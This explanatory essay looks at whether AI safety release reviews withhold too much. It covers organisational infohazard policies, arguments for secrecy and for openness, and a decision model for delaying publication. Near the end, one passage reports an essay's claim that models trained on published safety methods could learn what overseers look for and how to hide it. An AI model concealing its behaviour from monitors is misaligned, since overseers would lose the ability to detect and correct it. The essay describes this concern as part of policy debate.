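# Over-restriction of AI safety publications: what it costs when reviewers err toward secrecy

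## What does a release review decide, and what counts as restricting too much?

Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out when they do not. Its core is alignment research, which deals with the goals and behaviour that a system picks up in training. Much of this work is published in papers, blog posts and talks. Some organisations first hold a release review, in which someone decides which outsiders, if any, may see a result and when. Critics worry that cautious reviewers overestimate how much a safety result would help people build more powerful AI, and so hold back work that would have done good.

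A safety result can also help developers build stronger models, because knowledge of how an AI system works has more than one use. Interpretability, for example, is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model conceals anything from its users, so it maps what each part of the network does. It finds that a third of the network does almost nothing, which leaves the team less to search. An engineer at another company reads the team's paper and concludes that a network a third smaller would do the same job, so the same budget can now buy a stronger model.

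The example is invented, but organisations that do this work expect the problem. Conjecture, a London alignment company, treated it as certain in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that some of its staff would find ways to make AI more capable while looking for ways to make it safe. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worried in an early policy that it might learn something basic about how AI works that would speed up progress without a matching gain in safety. Writers in the field call such a result an infohazard, information that could cause harm if it spreads. Some prefer "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns it.

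The harm at issue is capability acceleration, meaning how much sooner more powerful AI arrives because a result was published. If another group would have found the idle third of the network four months later, the paper brought that discovery forward by four months, but if engineers already knew about it, the paper didn't bring it forward at all. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, suggests that researchers ask how likely another group is to make the same discovery, and how soon.

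### Two errors, one of them hard to see

Over-restriction means withholding a result whose publication would have done more good than harm, and under-restriction means publishing one that does more harm than good. Both definitions depend on the effects of publication, so a conscientious reviewer with sensible reasons can make either error.

People normally notice only under-restriction. When someone builds on a harmful paper, critics can often trace the harm back to it. When a reviewer holds a paper back, the loss is work that never happens, such as a student extending the method, a laboratory adopting the tool, or a sceptic finding a mistake. Outsiders can't complain because they don't know the paper exists, and even its authors can only guess at what it would have prompted. A reviewer can therefore expect blame for releasing a harmful paper but almost none for withholding a useful one,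 which is a reason to expect a drift toward caution whatever the true balance of harms. The harm of publishing can be hidden too, though, because a company that quietly uses an idea from an alignment paper need not cite it.

Partnership on AI observed that risk aversion can tempt an organisation not to publish research that is safe and beneficial, and it asks researchers to consider why they might, a year later, regret *not* publishing. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give a reason to favour withholding, which is that nobody can take back a disclosure, whereas an organisation can still release a result it has withheld. But later release does not fully make up for the months in which other researchers could have been using the result.

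### One review from start to finish

Conjecture's policy is among the most detailed public accounts of a release review for safety work. It covers only information that would hasten AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can), and it leaves out damage to the company's reputation. Its examples include code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, a faster training technique that has already been published, because the company feared that its interest would draw attention to the idea.

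Suppose a researcher there proposes an interpretability project that might also show how to train networks faster. Under the policy, it would go through these steps:

1. The project lead and an appointed "infohazard coordinator" discuss what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, who knows about it and who should. They then choose a class. Only listed individuals may know about a *secret* project. A *private* one is open to a looser group, such as all of Conjecture or a second alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a *public* one.
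2. Because the project "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", it starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the burden of proof falls on the coordinator if he wants to refuse.
3. The team draws up an access document, which lists everyone who knows and any details they may mention more widely. Written material goes into a folder that only those people can open, and by default they talk about the project instead of writing about it. To let in a new person, a member first asks the project lead and then gives the rest of the team a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection, and can veto an addition that the whole team supports.
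4. To move the project from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree.
5. To move it from private to public, every member must agree, and the team must also consult trusted people outside the company and win a strong majority of them.

The coordinator was Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, with a fixed order of succession. A second version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), lists the order by job title, starting with the chief executive, followed by two other senior officers and then the research leads. If anyone suspected Leahy of a deliberate leak, the next person in line would judge the case.

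For the outside check, Conjecture had in mind well-known alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. It was still approaching people when it published the policy, and the second version keeps the requirement but names no one. The policy therefore shows what Conjecture intended, but not how often outsiders voted or what they let through.

Under Conjecture's policy, restricting a project is much easier than publishing it. A single request can make a project secret. Publication needs the consent of everyone on the team and then of most of the outsiders consulted, so one objection from within the team can block release. The penalties also favor secrecy, since Conjecture promised to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose but set no penalty for keeping a harmless result secret.

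Conjecture chose this knowingly. It wrote that the policy "leans conservative" because a leak could be catastrophic, and it conceded that sealing off whole projects, instead of single insights, would make more things secret than necessary. It also recognized the drawback of secrecy, writing that 99% of ideas are "brain food" whose entire value lies in being shared. In one of its worked examples, staff may discuss an idea freely if it helps alignment and the chance of a capability boost is very small. But they must return to the cautious procedure if they have any doubt, and even a small chance of a boost leaves some doubt. Two careful employees could read that guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same experiment.

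Conjecture keeps results from doubtful projects internal unless someone decides to release them, which amounts to nondisclosure by default. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group in California, had already adopted such a rule in 2018.

### How far a result can travel

Three classes describe release only coarsely, and "public" alone covers very different kinds of release. Conjecture reminded its staff that a post on an alignment forum is public without being a press release.

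The narrowest release is a private document that two or three colleagues can open. The next step is to share it with the whole organisation, and then with a few trusted researchers elsewhere, who might see a draft on the understanding that they will not pass it on. Anyone can read a post on a specialist forum, though most readers are specialists. A preprint reaches more of the machine learning field, and a paper at a large conference reaches more still. In the widest release, researchers also promote the conference paper with talks, press coverage and code that readers can run straight away. Sharing a result first with a small trusted circle and widening the circle later is called graded release, or differential publishing.

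Reviewers can decide when to release work and which parts to release, as well as who sees it. Partnership on AI describes several options for timing: an organisation may wait until safeguards exist, release in stages, wait for an outside event (such as another group coming close to the same result), announce a release date in advance, or set a date to reconsider. It may also release some parts of the work, such as the insight, data, trained model or code, and withhold others. Code that trains a model on one graphics processor is less open to malicious use than code that scales easily to hundreds.

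Wasil and colleagues stress that these decisions are not all or nothing. Over-restriction therefore comes in degrees. A reviewer restricts too much by sharing a result with only five colleagues when the whole field could have used it, or by holding for a year what could safely have been released after a month.

### Acceleration, misuse and commercial advantage

Organisations withhold results for several reasons, which are easy to confuse because the outcome looks the same from outside. The dispute over safety publications is mainly about capability acceleration. The reviewer fears that a result would help competent developers, even well-meaning ones, reach powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it.

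Misuse is a separate concern because it involves a reader who wants to hurt people. It is the main concern in work that combines AI and biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, proposes that developers share results of biological safety tests more widely only when they have high confidence that doing so will not create hazards. Apollo Research's early policy listed exploitation by bad actors and faster AI progress as separate downsides of publishing.

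A company protecting its commercial advantage worries about readers at rival firms and wants to avoid a loss to itself. It can also give one of the other motives as its reason for secrecy. Partnership on AI describes a firm that claims to restrict release out of responsibility when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. The motives often coincide, too. The first item on Conjecture's list of infohazards is code that trains networks faster, which most AI companies would want to keep as a trade secret anyway.

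The distinction matters because evidence can refute one reason for withholding without affecting the others. If safety papers turned out to barely speed up AI, there would be no case for withholding them on grounds of acceleration, but there would still be a case for keeping quiet about tests on pathogens, and the company would still have an interest in protecting its trade secrets.

### What organisations say they do

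Apollo Research's current statement is the closest to Conjecture's approach. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo to differential publishing. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to lower it. Apollo's earlier policy also started projects at the highest level, and it used the same three class names as Conjecture's. Under that policy, the director decided by default after consulting the people who proposed the project, and leaned toward caution in unclear cases, though Apollo also promised to actively try to publish everything it deemed safe. The 2025 statement is vaguer about the reason for restricting research. It refers to "some risks" if research reaches certain parties, and no longer mentions the pace of AI progress.

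METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, mostly protects other people's confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. The strictest level covers information about unreleased models, which staff refer to by codenames. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more freely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. The post doesn't include a test for whether publishing something would accelerate AI capabilities.

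The British government restricts some of its AI safety research and encourages openness in other areas. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* explains that the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. It also omits the details of research on dual-use science, where AI skill at scientific tasks could also help an attacker. When the institute was called the AI Safety Institute, it had already kept its testing methods confidential to prevent manipulation and planned to publish only a selection of results. In June 2026, however, it announced that it was open-sourcing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. The institute also leads a £15 million fund for alignment research, which encourages openness. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants how they will spread their findings and does not mention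 a release review.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published written rules for reviewing safety papers, though some general commitments are public. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, from 2022, promised to share alignment work openly "when it's safe to do so". In late 2025, the company opened a blog for its alignment researchers. The introductory post, *Hello World*, promised to share work earlier and more often, including work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

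Some safety results go unpublished for lack of a suitable venue, so not every unpublished result is a case of over-restriction. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the alignment team, speaking personally, recalled finding more safety research at the company than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog and with nowhere else to go. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that secrecy may not have been what kept that work internal.

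Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* describes "a steady stream of safety-oriented research" that the company releases to benefit the AI community. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up AI progress. These positions sort research by type, which leaves open how to treat a safety result that also advances capabilities.

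Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's release review from anonymous testimony. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) repeats the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published. The motive in these accounts is commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses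 in OpenAI's. Research that exposes weaknesses in a model can be safety research, so restricting papers for commercial reasons can keep safety work from the public without anyone considering whether publishing it would speed up AI.

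## Why do some researchers want reviewers to err toward secrecy?

Conjecture's rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. Researchers who defend that arrangement start from an idea called differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, a reviewer has to ask whether a paper helps safety more than it helps dangerous work. The arguments for caution rest mostly on reasoning and personal judgement, and very little on measurement.

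### A race between two kinds of work

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, takes the most restrictive position, that nearly all ideas and results about AI should stay in private conversation between trusted alignment researchers. Leake thinks it is much easier to build some superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) than to build one with the right aims, and that many more people, with far more money, are trying to do the easier thing. In Leake's view, alignment researchers therefore need to finish first, but don't need to finish as fast as possible. Leake wants reviewers to ask whether a publication helps alignment more than capabilities, and believes it almost never does.

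Some researchers favor secrecy partly because anyone can read an interpretability paper, and most of the people who can use it are trying to build stronger AI. Leake adds that a design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from a design for a dangerous one, so a developer who copies it carelessly may build the dangerous one. Leake also suspects that alignment researchers reason better than most and so need fewer outside ideas, which would mean capabilities researchers gain more from each publication.

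Leake rejects the common arguments that an idea is safe to publish because it is already public or too minor to matter. Engineers may know about an idea without making full use of it, so a post that draws their attention to it can still do harm. Leake also argues that even a small push in the wrong direction counts against publishing. Leake grants that alignment is harder to solve if researchers can't talk publicly, but considers the present habit of open publication worse.

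Critics use the same headcount to argue the opposite. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 equally able people work on safety. If all 100 switched to capabilities, they would add 10% to that effort, and their safety papers presumably add much less to it. If secrecy made the 100 half as productive, it would halve the speed of safety work to slow capabilities work by a few percent, which is a bad trade if the two are in a race. The numbers are illustrative, but the critics believe the real ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is above ten to one.

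However, that calculation may understate what one safety paper can do for capabilities. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner starts with a rough count of 300,000 people working on AI and 300 working on alignment, then looks at one topic, robustness, which means keeping an AI system reliable when it meets unusual inputs. ICML, a large machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of that subfield. Many of those papers concern present-day products, and Steiner guesses that the work relevant to superintelligence is small enough to shrink the "crowd" around a safety researcher to about ten.

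Steiner still doesn't recommend silence. He thinks researchers have to accept that useful work will also advance capabilities somewhat, and that they should mostly avoid research whose results would be bad for others to know.

Counting readers therefore isn't enough to tell whether a paper does more good than harm, because that depends on how much the paper changes what each group of readers does. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly argues that even for a technical advance in safety, it matters who receives the idea and what they do with it. The essay gives no simple rule for working this out. Leake gives one, but it assumes that capabilities researchers nearly always gain more, which is the point in dispute.

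### When interpretability starts to work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which adopted nondisclosure by default in 2018, makes a narrower case. He has long supported interpretability research but worries about what happens if it succeeds. Some who share his worry think that safety requires enough understanding to write by hand a program that performs about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Anyone who understood that much could probably also design a better model.

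Soares guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to such insights, and he thought secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected interpretability researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, so they would have to start keeping their work private before they reached that point. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that this would slow research, and left researchers to decide whether that was worthwhile.

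*A note about differential technological development* uses a toy model to explain why he puts so much weight on time. In the model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces. A publication that brings AGI forward by two years would leave only 24 years, too few to finish any of them, even if it also completed the other 900 person-years of work.

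Soares made up the numbers and says that his real view is more complicated. Still, the model shows how a result could complete a great deal of safety work and leave the world worse off. Much depends on how much of alignment has to happen in sequence. One commenter on the note pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among people than theory is, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve. Another commenter asked Soares to estimate the size of the effect, since a paper's effect on when AGI arrives might be small compared with, for example, its effect on the attitudes of the people who build AI.

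AI systems that do research could make the distinction more important. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that, for technological progress in general, more research effort helps only as far as people can divide and coordinate the work. AI agents could supply plenty of cheap labour for the 900 person-years without shortening the 25-year pieces, unless they also found ways to split those up.

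The toy model leaves out how secrecy affects the long pieces. If one researcher finishes the first step and keeps it private, the person who would have taken the second step can't start. Secrecy gains time by slowing the builders of powerful AI, but it can lose time by slowing the research that Soares most wants to protect. His network would avoid much of this loss if the right people belonged to it, but someone would have to choose them before knowing who will have the next useful idea, and then check whether they were keeping their promise.

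The proposal also requires someone to notice when interpretability has become good enough to be dangerous. If researchers notice only after several important papers have come out, closing the network will keep only later results private. This is a reason to start being careful before the danger is obvious, but it doesn't justify withholding most interpretability work while the field is still far from that point, and Soares did not ask for that.

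### Is a small circle enough?

James Payor, another researcher who worries about open interpretability work, thinks people overestimate the benefits of publishing their work compared with keeping it within a local group. If 20 good colleagues already read a draft and build on it, reaching thousands of strangers may add little benefit, while most of the risk comes from those strangers.

Payor believes he has repeatedly seen researchers come to understand a network a little better, and someone then use that understanding to design a better network or train a larger one. The researchers understand the new system less well than the old one. His example is Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which tries to trace how the design behind today's language models computes its answers. Payor admires the work and was glad to read it, but he expected its publication to do harm, partly because it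 also inspired people who were trying to invent better designs.

He also distrusts the prestige that comes with publication. If most of the audience builds stronger AI, they will give the most credit to work that helps them do so. He would rather recruit through workshops and small conferences, where the organisers can choose whom to invite.

When other researchers asked how a trusted group would work beyond a single organisation, Payor had no good answer. He mostly meant keeping work within one research group. He suggested a website where authors choose who may read each paper, perhaps with a legal promise not to use it for capabilities, but he wasn't sure it would work. Leake said that no system for private sharing existed, and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime.

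How well a local group can replace publication depends on who is in it. An independent researcher may have no group at all. A safety team at a large AI company may have dozens of expert colleagues, but people in the same building are developing the company's next model, so a result that stays local still reaches some of the engineers best able to use it. Payor's advice best suits a fairly large organisation that does only safety research, and few such organisations exist.

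Payor also conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction. His view that authors overestimate the value of publishing is a personal impression, and others in the same discussion had the opposite impression. They thought the main benefit of the transformer circuits work was that it could draw many outside researchers into interpretability, most of whom Anthropic could not have identified beforehand.

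### Waiting for someone else to publish

Steven Byrnes, who does alignment research based on neuroscience, withholds some of his ideas and publishes others. He argues for withholding ideas that would be important if true and that anyone building AGI would have to discover anyway. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* and the discussion below it, he imagines that he knows a secret, X, that is a key ingredient of AGI, and that another safety researcher says X would help her work out a useful alignment idea, Y.

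Byrnes would not tell her. He says someone will publish X sooner or later, and she can start on Y then. Meanwhile, she has plenty of other safety work to do, and she can plan for each possible answer to her question. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work on Y, and the company can move more slowly because its rivals don't have X. If X is false, the field loses nothing by not hearing about it.

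If Byrnes waits, safety researchers lose the head start they could have had on Y. Suppose it is January 2027, and builders would find X on their own in January 2029 and then need another year to build AGI. Suppose also that they would take a year to notice X if Byrnes published it now. The table compares his options.

| What Byrnes does | AGI arrives | Time to work on Y before AGI | Time for all other safety work |
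|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes X now | January 2029 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Waits for the builders to publish X | January 2030 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Shares X privately, with no leak | January 2030 | 3 years | 3 years |

In this example, waiting gives safety researchers one more year for other work but one year less for Y. Waiting is a good choice if Y is one useful project among many, but a bad one if safety depends on Y and Y takes two years. Byrnes's case is much stronger if builders would notice X immediately. Publishing would then bring AGI in January 2028, leaving researchers one year for Y, the same as if they had waited, and two years less for other work.

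Private sharing is better than both alternatives in the table, as long as nobody leaks. Byrnes considers it in a footnote but sets it aside because he may not know the other person well, she may plan to publish, and keeping secrets can be a burden. These concerns are reasonable about a stranger, but they matter less inside an organisation that already has rules for sharing work with a trusted circle.

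Byrnes himself gives good reasons why losing a head start could matter a lot. Most of his essay argues against leaving safety work until AGI is close, because developers will then be in a hurry and hiring ten times as many people will not make the work go ten times faster. New concepts can take years to develop and more years to be accepted, and software tools take time to build and test. If Y is that kind of work, waiting for X delays it until the period when, by Byrnes's own account, researchers will have the least time for it.

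His fallback, in which a company keeps X secret and its own safety team works on Y, gives outside researchers no chance to contribute. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the wider scientific community should be able to do alignment research on the latest models and criticise a company's case that its system is safe, without terrorists getting the models themselves. A commenter on Steiner's essay also worried about secrecy among safety researchers. Software that lets a language model pursue tasks on its own had surprised many people who worry about alignment, though some had foreseen it. The commenter feared that withholding such insights would leave safety researchers less prepared than the engineers who were discussing them openly, but still favoured keeping most secrecy policies as they were.

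Byrnes's argument also applies to only some of the work that release reviewers handle. Builders of AGI may have to discover how to train a network efficiently, but they can build it without a test for deception or a report that a popular safety method fails. If the author withholds that kind of result, there is no reason to expect anyone else to publish it while building AGI, so it may never be published.

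Withholding a false idea still does some harm, because its author loses the chance of correction and may keep basing plans on it. Byrnes applies his rule case by case rather than withholding everything. He finds these decisions stressful and says he will never know whether he made them correctly.

### Publication is permanent, but delay has a price

Wasil and colleagues favoured secrecy because an organisation can reverse a decision to withhold a paper but not a decision to publish it. Economists similarly argue that waiting to make an irreversible investment can be worthwhile if more information is coming. A reviewer who holds a paper for a year may learn that it is harmless, or that publishing it would have been a disaster.

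The value of waiting depends on how much benefit disappears in the meantime. Suppose that publication would bring a benefit B, and that there is a probability p that it would also cause a harm H, which is larger than B. Publishing now is worth B − pH on average. Now suppose that the reviewer waits a year, learns for certain whether the paper is harmful, and publishes it only if it is safe. If the delay destroys a fraction d of the benefit, waiting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d)B. Waiting is the better choice when

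H / B > 1 + d(1 − p) / p.

If delay doesn't reduce a result's value, d is zero, and waiting is always better because H is larger than B. But many safety results are useful only until powerful AI arrives, because they are meant to help people prepare for it. If such a result is equally useful in every remaining year, a one-year delay loses a larger share of its value the sooner powerful AI arrives.

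Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely on how long that will be. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The dates aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ, and the institute's is especially demanding, but they give a reviewer a sense of the range.

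A one-year delay starting in October 2026 would use up just over half of the time until August 2028, about a sixth of the time until October 2032, and about 4% of the time until 2050. If the paper has a 10% chance of being harmful, then by the formula, waiting is better only if the harm would be nearly six times the benefit for the 2028 date, 2.5 times for 2032, and about 1.4 times for 2050.

These figures show that a reviewer can't assume withholding is harmless just because it is reversible. The calculation makes waiting look better by assuming that the reviewer knows the truth after a year. If the reviewer learns nothing and circumstances haven't changed, waiting has only reduced the paper's value. The figures don't show that reviewers who expect AGI soon should publish more. If little time remains, each month of acceleration takes away a larger share of it, so H rises along with the loss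 from delay.

Some results lose their value faster than others. A mathematical theorem about goals may be as useful in five years as it is today, but a method for finding hidden behaviour in one generation of models may be out of date once developers change the design. Steiner thinks that "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly" and sees only niche uses for unpublished research. A delay can also continue after the reason for it has gone, because someone has to reopen the case. Under rules like Conjecture's, that person would need the whole team's agreement to make the work public.

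Publication can't be undone, but its harm isn't unlimited, because another group might soon have found the same result. A reviewer still needs to estimate how much sooner publication would bring powerful AI.

Permanence matters in a different way for research on catching a misbehaving AI. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that developers train new models on internet text that includes published safety methods, and that models may learn from it what their overseers look for and how to hide it. The essay does not measure this effect.

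## Do reviewers overestimate how much a result will speed up capabilities?

To estimate how much sooner a publication would bring powerful AI, a reviewer has to guess how strangers will use the published work. Critics of secrecy think cautious reviewers overestimate the speedup, and they have proposed several causes. Some of these would make a reviewer's estimate too high. Others would make her withhold too much even when her estimate is right, because she minds publishing something harmful more than withholding something useful. Better evidence can correct a wrong estimate, but it does little for a reviewer who fears blame.

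### Why a secret idea can seem more powerful than it is

Beren Millidge, an alignment researcher, believed in secrecy when he entered the field but turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. His main complaint, set out in 2023, is that people who keep an idea secret stop learning about it.

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change that might make networks train much faster. If she considers it dangerous, she has little reason to build it, since that would be capabilities work and her colleagues may disapprove. She also has little reason to spend days searching the literature for an idea she doesn't intend to use. And she can't ask outsiders, who might tell her it fails. So she keeps believing the idea is new and powerful. She may also conclude that dangerous ideas are common, which will make her more suspicious of the next one.

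Millidge thinks most ideas that seem likely to improve capabilities don't work. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they test ideas quickly and build on each other's results, so if nobody uses an obvious improvement, someone has probably already tried it. Negative results are hard to publish, so an idea that looks new may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

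In a hypothetical case where one idea in 20 works, and a working idea brings powerful AI forward by 60 days, the average idea brings it forward by three days. A reviewer who assumes every idea works would overestimate the average speedup twentyfold.

The argument applies better to ideas than to finished papers. By the time a paper reaches a release review, its authors have usually run experiments and read the related work. They still don't know whether the method works on much larger models or whether anyone will adopt it, but they know more than Millidge's secretive researcher. Under rules like Conjecture's, however, a project starts as secret when in doubt, possibly before anyone has run an experiment.

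Millidge also thinks secrecy confers status. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea implies that he is clever and responsible, and nobody can check because he can't reveal the idea. If it is worthless, he faces no consequences for overstating it. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high. He thinks people can fall into the habit without meaning to deceive anyone, but he also warns that a cynical leader could use secrecy to avoid questions.

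In a separate discussion of interpretability, a commenter similarly complained that LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable. But publishing also brings prestige, and James Payor worried that much of it comes from people who build stronger AI. Which kind of prestige influences a researcher more probably depends on whether they want the respect of a small alignment group or of a conference audience.

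### Fear of doing harm, and fear of blame

*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 post, criticises alignment researchers for holding back work in case it speeds up AI. In the comments, its author suggested that loss aversion is another cause, since people fear making AI risk worse more than they value making it better. The author also blamed status quo bias, because people feel responsible for the results of acting but not for the results of doing nothing.

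Fear may also distort how likely things seem. Most effects of a publication are indirect and uncertain, and the author thinks that frightened people doubt the good effects but believe the bad ones. For example, they readily accept that a capabilities paper will hasten disaster, but doubt that the danger becomes more credible to others when AI researchers worry about it, even though both claims depend on a long chain of events.

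Of these causes, only the distortion of probabilities would make a reviewer overestimate the acceleration. Loss aversion and status quo bias would lead her to withhold too much even if her estimate were correct.

According to someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted in the post, staff believed that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They worried that if people at MIRI discussed their work with other alignment researchers, that way of thinking might spread through the field, reach OpenAI and speed up its progress. The person quoted later decided that MIRI hadn't had enough evidence for this worry and had been too secretive.

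Each step in that story is plausible, but all of them have to happen. If the thinking had an even chance of spreading, then of reaching OpenAI, and then of making a difference there, all three would happen one time in eight. Someone who judges the story by how plausible each step sounds will overestimate the danger. Reviewers should apply the same discount to long chains that end in a benefit to safety.

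Steven Byrnes, replying to *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, said he couldn't tell who was right about MIRI because he didn't know its secrets. He also suggested, without endorsing the idea, that some people follow a rule like "first, do no harm". A reviewer who follows that rule may estimate the acceleration correctly and still favor secrecy, because she thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal amount of it. No measurement of acceleration would prove that view wrong.

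Blaming reviewers more for releasing a harmful paper than for withholding a harmless one mainly affects their decisions, but it could also raise their estimates of capability gains over time. Suppose a reviewer releases 80 papers and withholds 20. If two of the 80 help capabilities, she may hear about it, but if 15 of the 20 were harmless, she will probably never find out. Nearly all the mistakes she learns about will therefore be ones where she was too lenient. The 78 uneventful releases should reassure her, if she remembers them as well as the two bad ones.

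Ethics committees, which decide whether research on people may go ahead, face a similar imbalance. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* reports a survey of investigators in which 40% mentioned disagreements with ethics committees. They thought the committees might know too little about the safety of such research or be too averse to risk. One respondent pointed out that people visit websites about suicide anyway, and that a study gives them more support than they would usually get. Critics of secrecy argue similarly that engineers already know what a safety paper would tell them. However, the respondents needed approval for their own research, and the survey recorded their opinions without checking whether the committees were wrong.

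*Medical students as human subjects in educational research* provides a more direct comparison because seven boards considered the same plan for a trial of computer-based lessons. One board gave it a full review, four gave it a faster review and two exempted it from review. This disagreement doesn't show which boards were right about how much scrutiny the trial needed. Unequal blame is a sensible explanation for excess caution, but it still needs a direct test because neither study measured the effect of blame.

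### Researchers who say they have seen it

Several researchers say they have watched people overestimate the danger of their own work. Millidge recalls hearing many times about supposedly very dangerous ideas, then finding that they had been in the machine learning literature for years. Their published results were mixed, which explained why they weren't better known. He doesn't identify the ideas or say how many cases he saw. He could also judge only the ideas people shared with him, and someone with a truly powerful one might have kept it from him.

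Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks that people new to alignment "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He was commenting on the post *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, which urged authors to assess carefully whether their alignment ideas might do harm. Nanda argued that a beginner's first project is very unlikely to matter much, and that the post asked beginners questions he found hard to answer about his own work. When the post's author objected that publication could have irreversible consequences, Nanda replied that the same is true of almost any comment on the internet, and that the author would also have to show that the expected consequences were large to justify caution.

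Another commenter agreed with Nanda about beginners, despite believing that the alignment field may have done great harm by accelerating AI. This commenter worried mainly about researchers with years of experience who had made progress on the broader problems of building AGI. The agreement carries some weight because it comes from someone who takes the danger of acceleration seriously.

The post's author later added a note saying they no longer strongly supported it and accepted Nanda's criticism. They had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous a piece of research might be, and so determined never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, that they held back their own progress. They still thought researchers should withhold work that plainly advances capabilities, and that parts of the analysis might be useful.

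Paul Christiano extends the criticism beyond beginners. He says people who discuss these side effects often don't know the facts and tend to overestimate how much the safety community's research matters. He has a stake in the question, since his early work on training AI with human feedback is one of critics' main examples of safety research that sped up AI.

All of this is testimony from people with a view on the question. Millidge was arguing against secrecy, Nanda works in a field whose openness is under dispute, and the author who changed their mind was describing a single case. None of them compared a set of predictions with what happened after publication. Their accounts make it likely that some alignment researchers have overestimated the danger, but we can't tell from them how many did or by how much.

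### Authors have reasons to see no danger

Publication helps authors find jobs, funding and collaborators, so they have an incentive to believe that their work is harmless. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* describes how an author might justify developing an idea because it could have a real impact on alignment, then justify publishing it because it's "probably not that good of an idea anyway".

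Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who works on safety, sees this kind of motivated reasoning as a reason for a strict rule that researchers should aim for minimal side effects on general capabilities. He agrees that, in principle, research is good if it improves safety enough relative to capabilities. But he doesn't want researchers to choose projects by estimating that ratio, because the estimates are uncertain, and competition and the large rewards for building more powerful models put pressure on researchers. Someone who may accept a little acceleration in exchange for a lot of safety can too easily conclude that her favourite project qualifies.

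Hendrycks also wants researchers to measure those side effects. In image recognition, for instance, they can check whether a safety method improves accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of how well a model identifies what is in a picture. Hendrycks says that methods for resisting images designed to fool a model tend to lower ImageNet accuracy, so they pass this check. A benchmark leaves less room for wishful thinking than a researcher's intuition does. But it can't show whether a paper will give someone else an idea for a better network, which is a large part of what Soares and Payor fear.

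Christiano objected that Hendrycks's rule would exclude some of the best work. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress with none, and he hadn't seen reasonable rough calculations that supported so much concern about side effects. The disagreement is partly about how far researchers can trust their own estimates of those side effects. Christiano's approach gets more safety from the same effort if the estimates are honest, but Hendrycks's rule may do better, even though it rejects some good projects, if researchers routinely convince themselves that their work is harmless.

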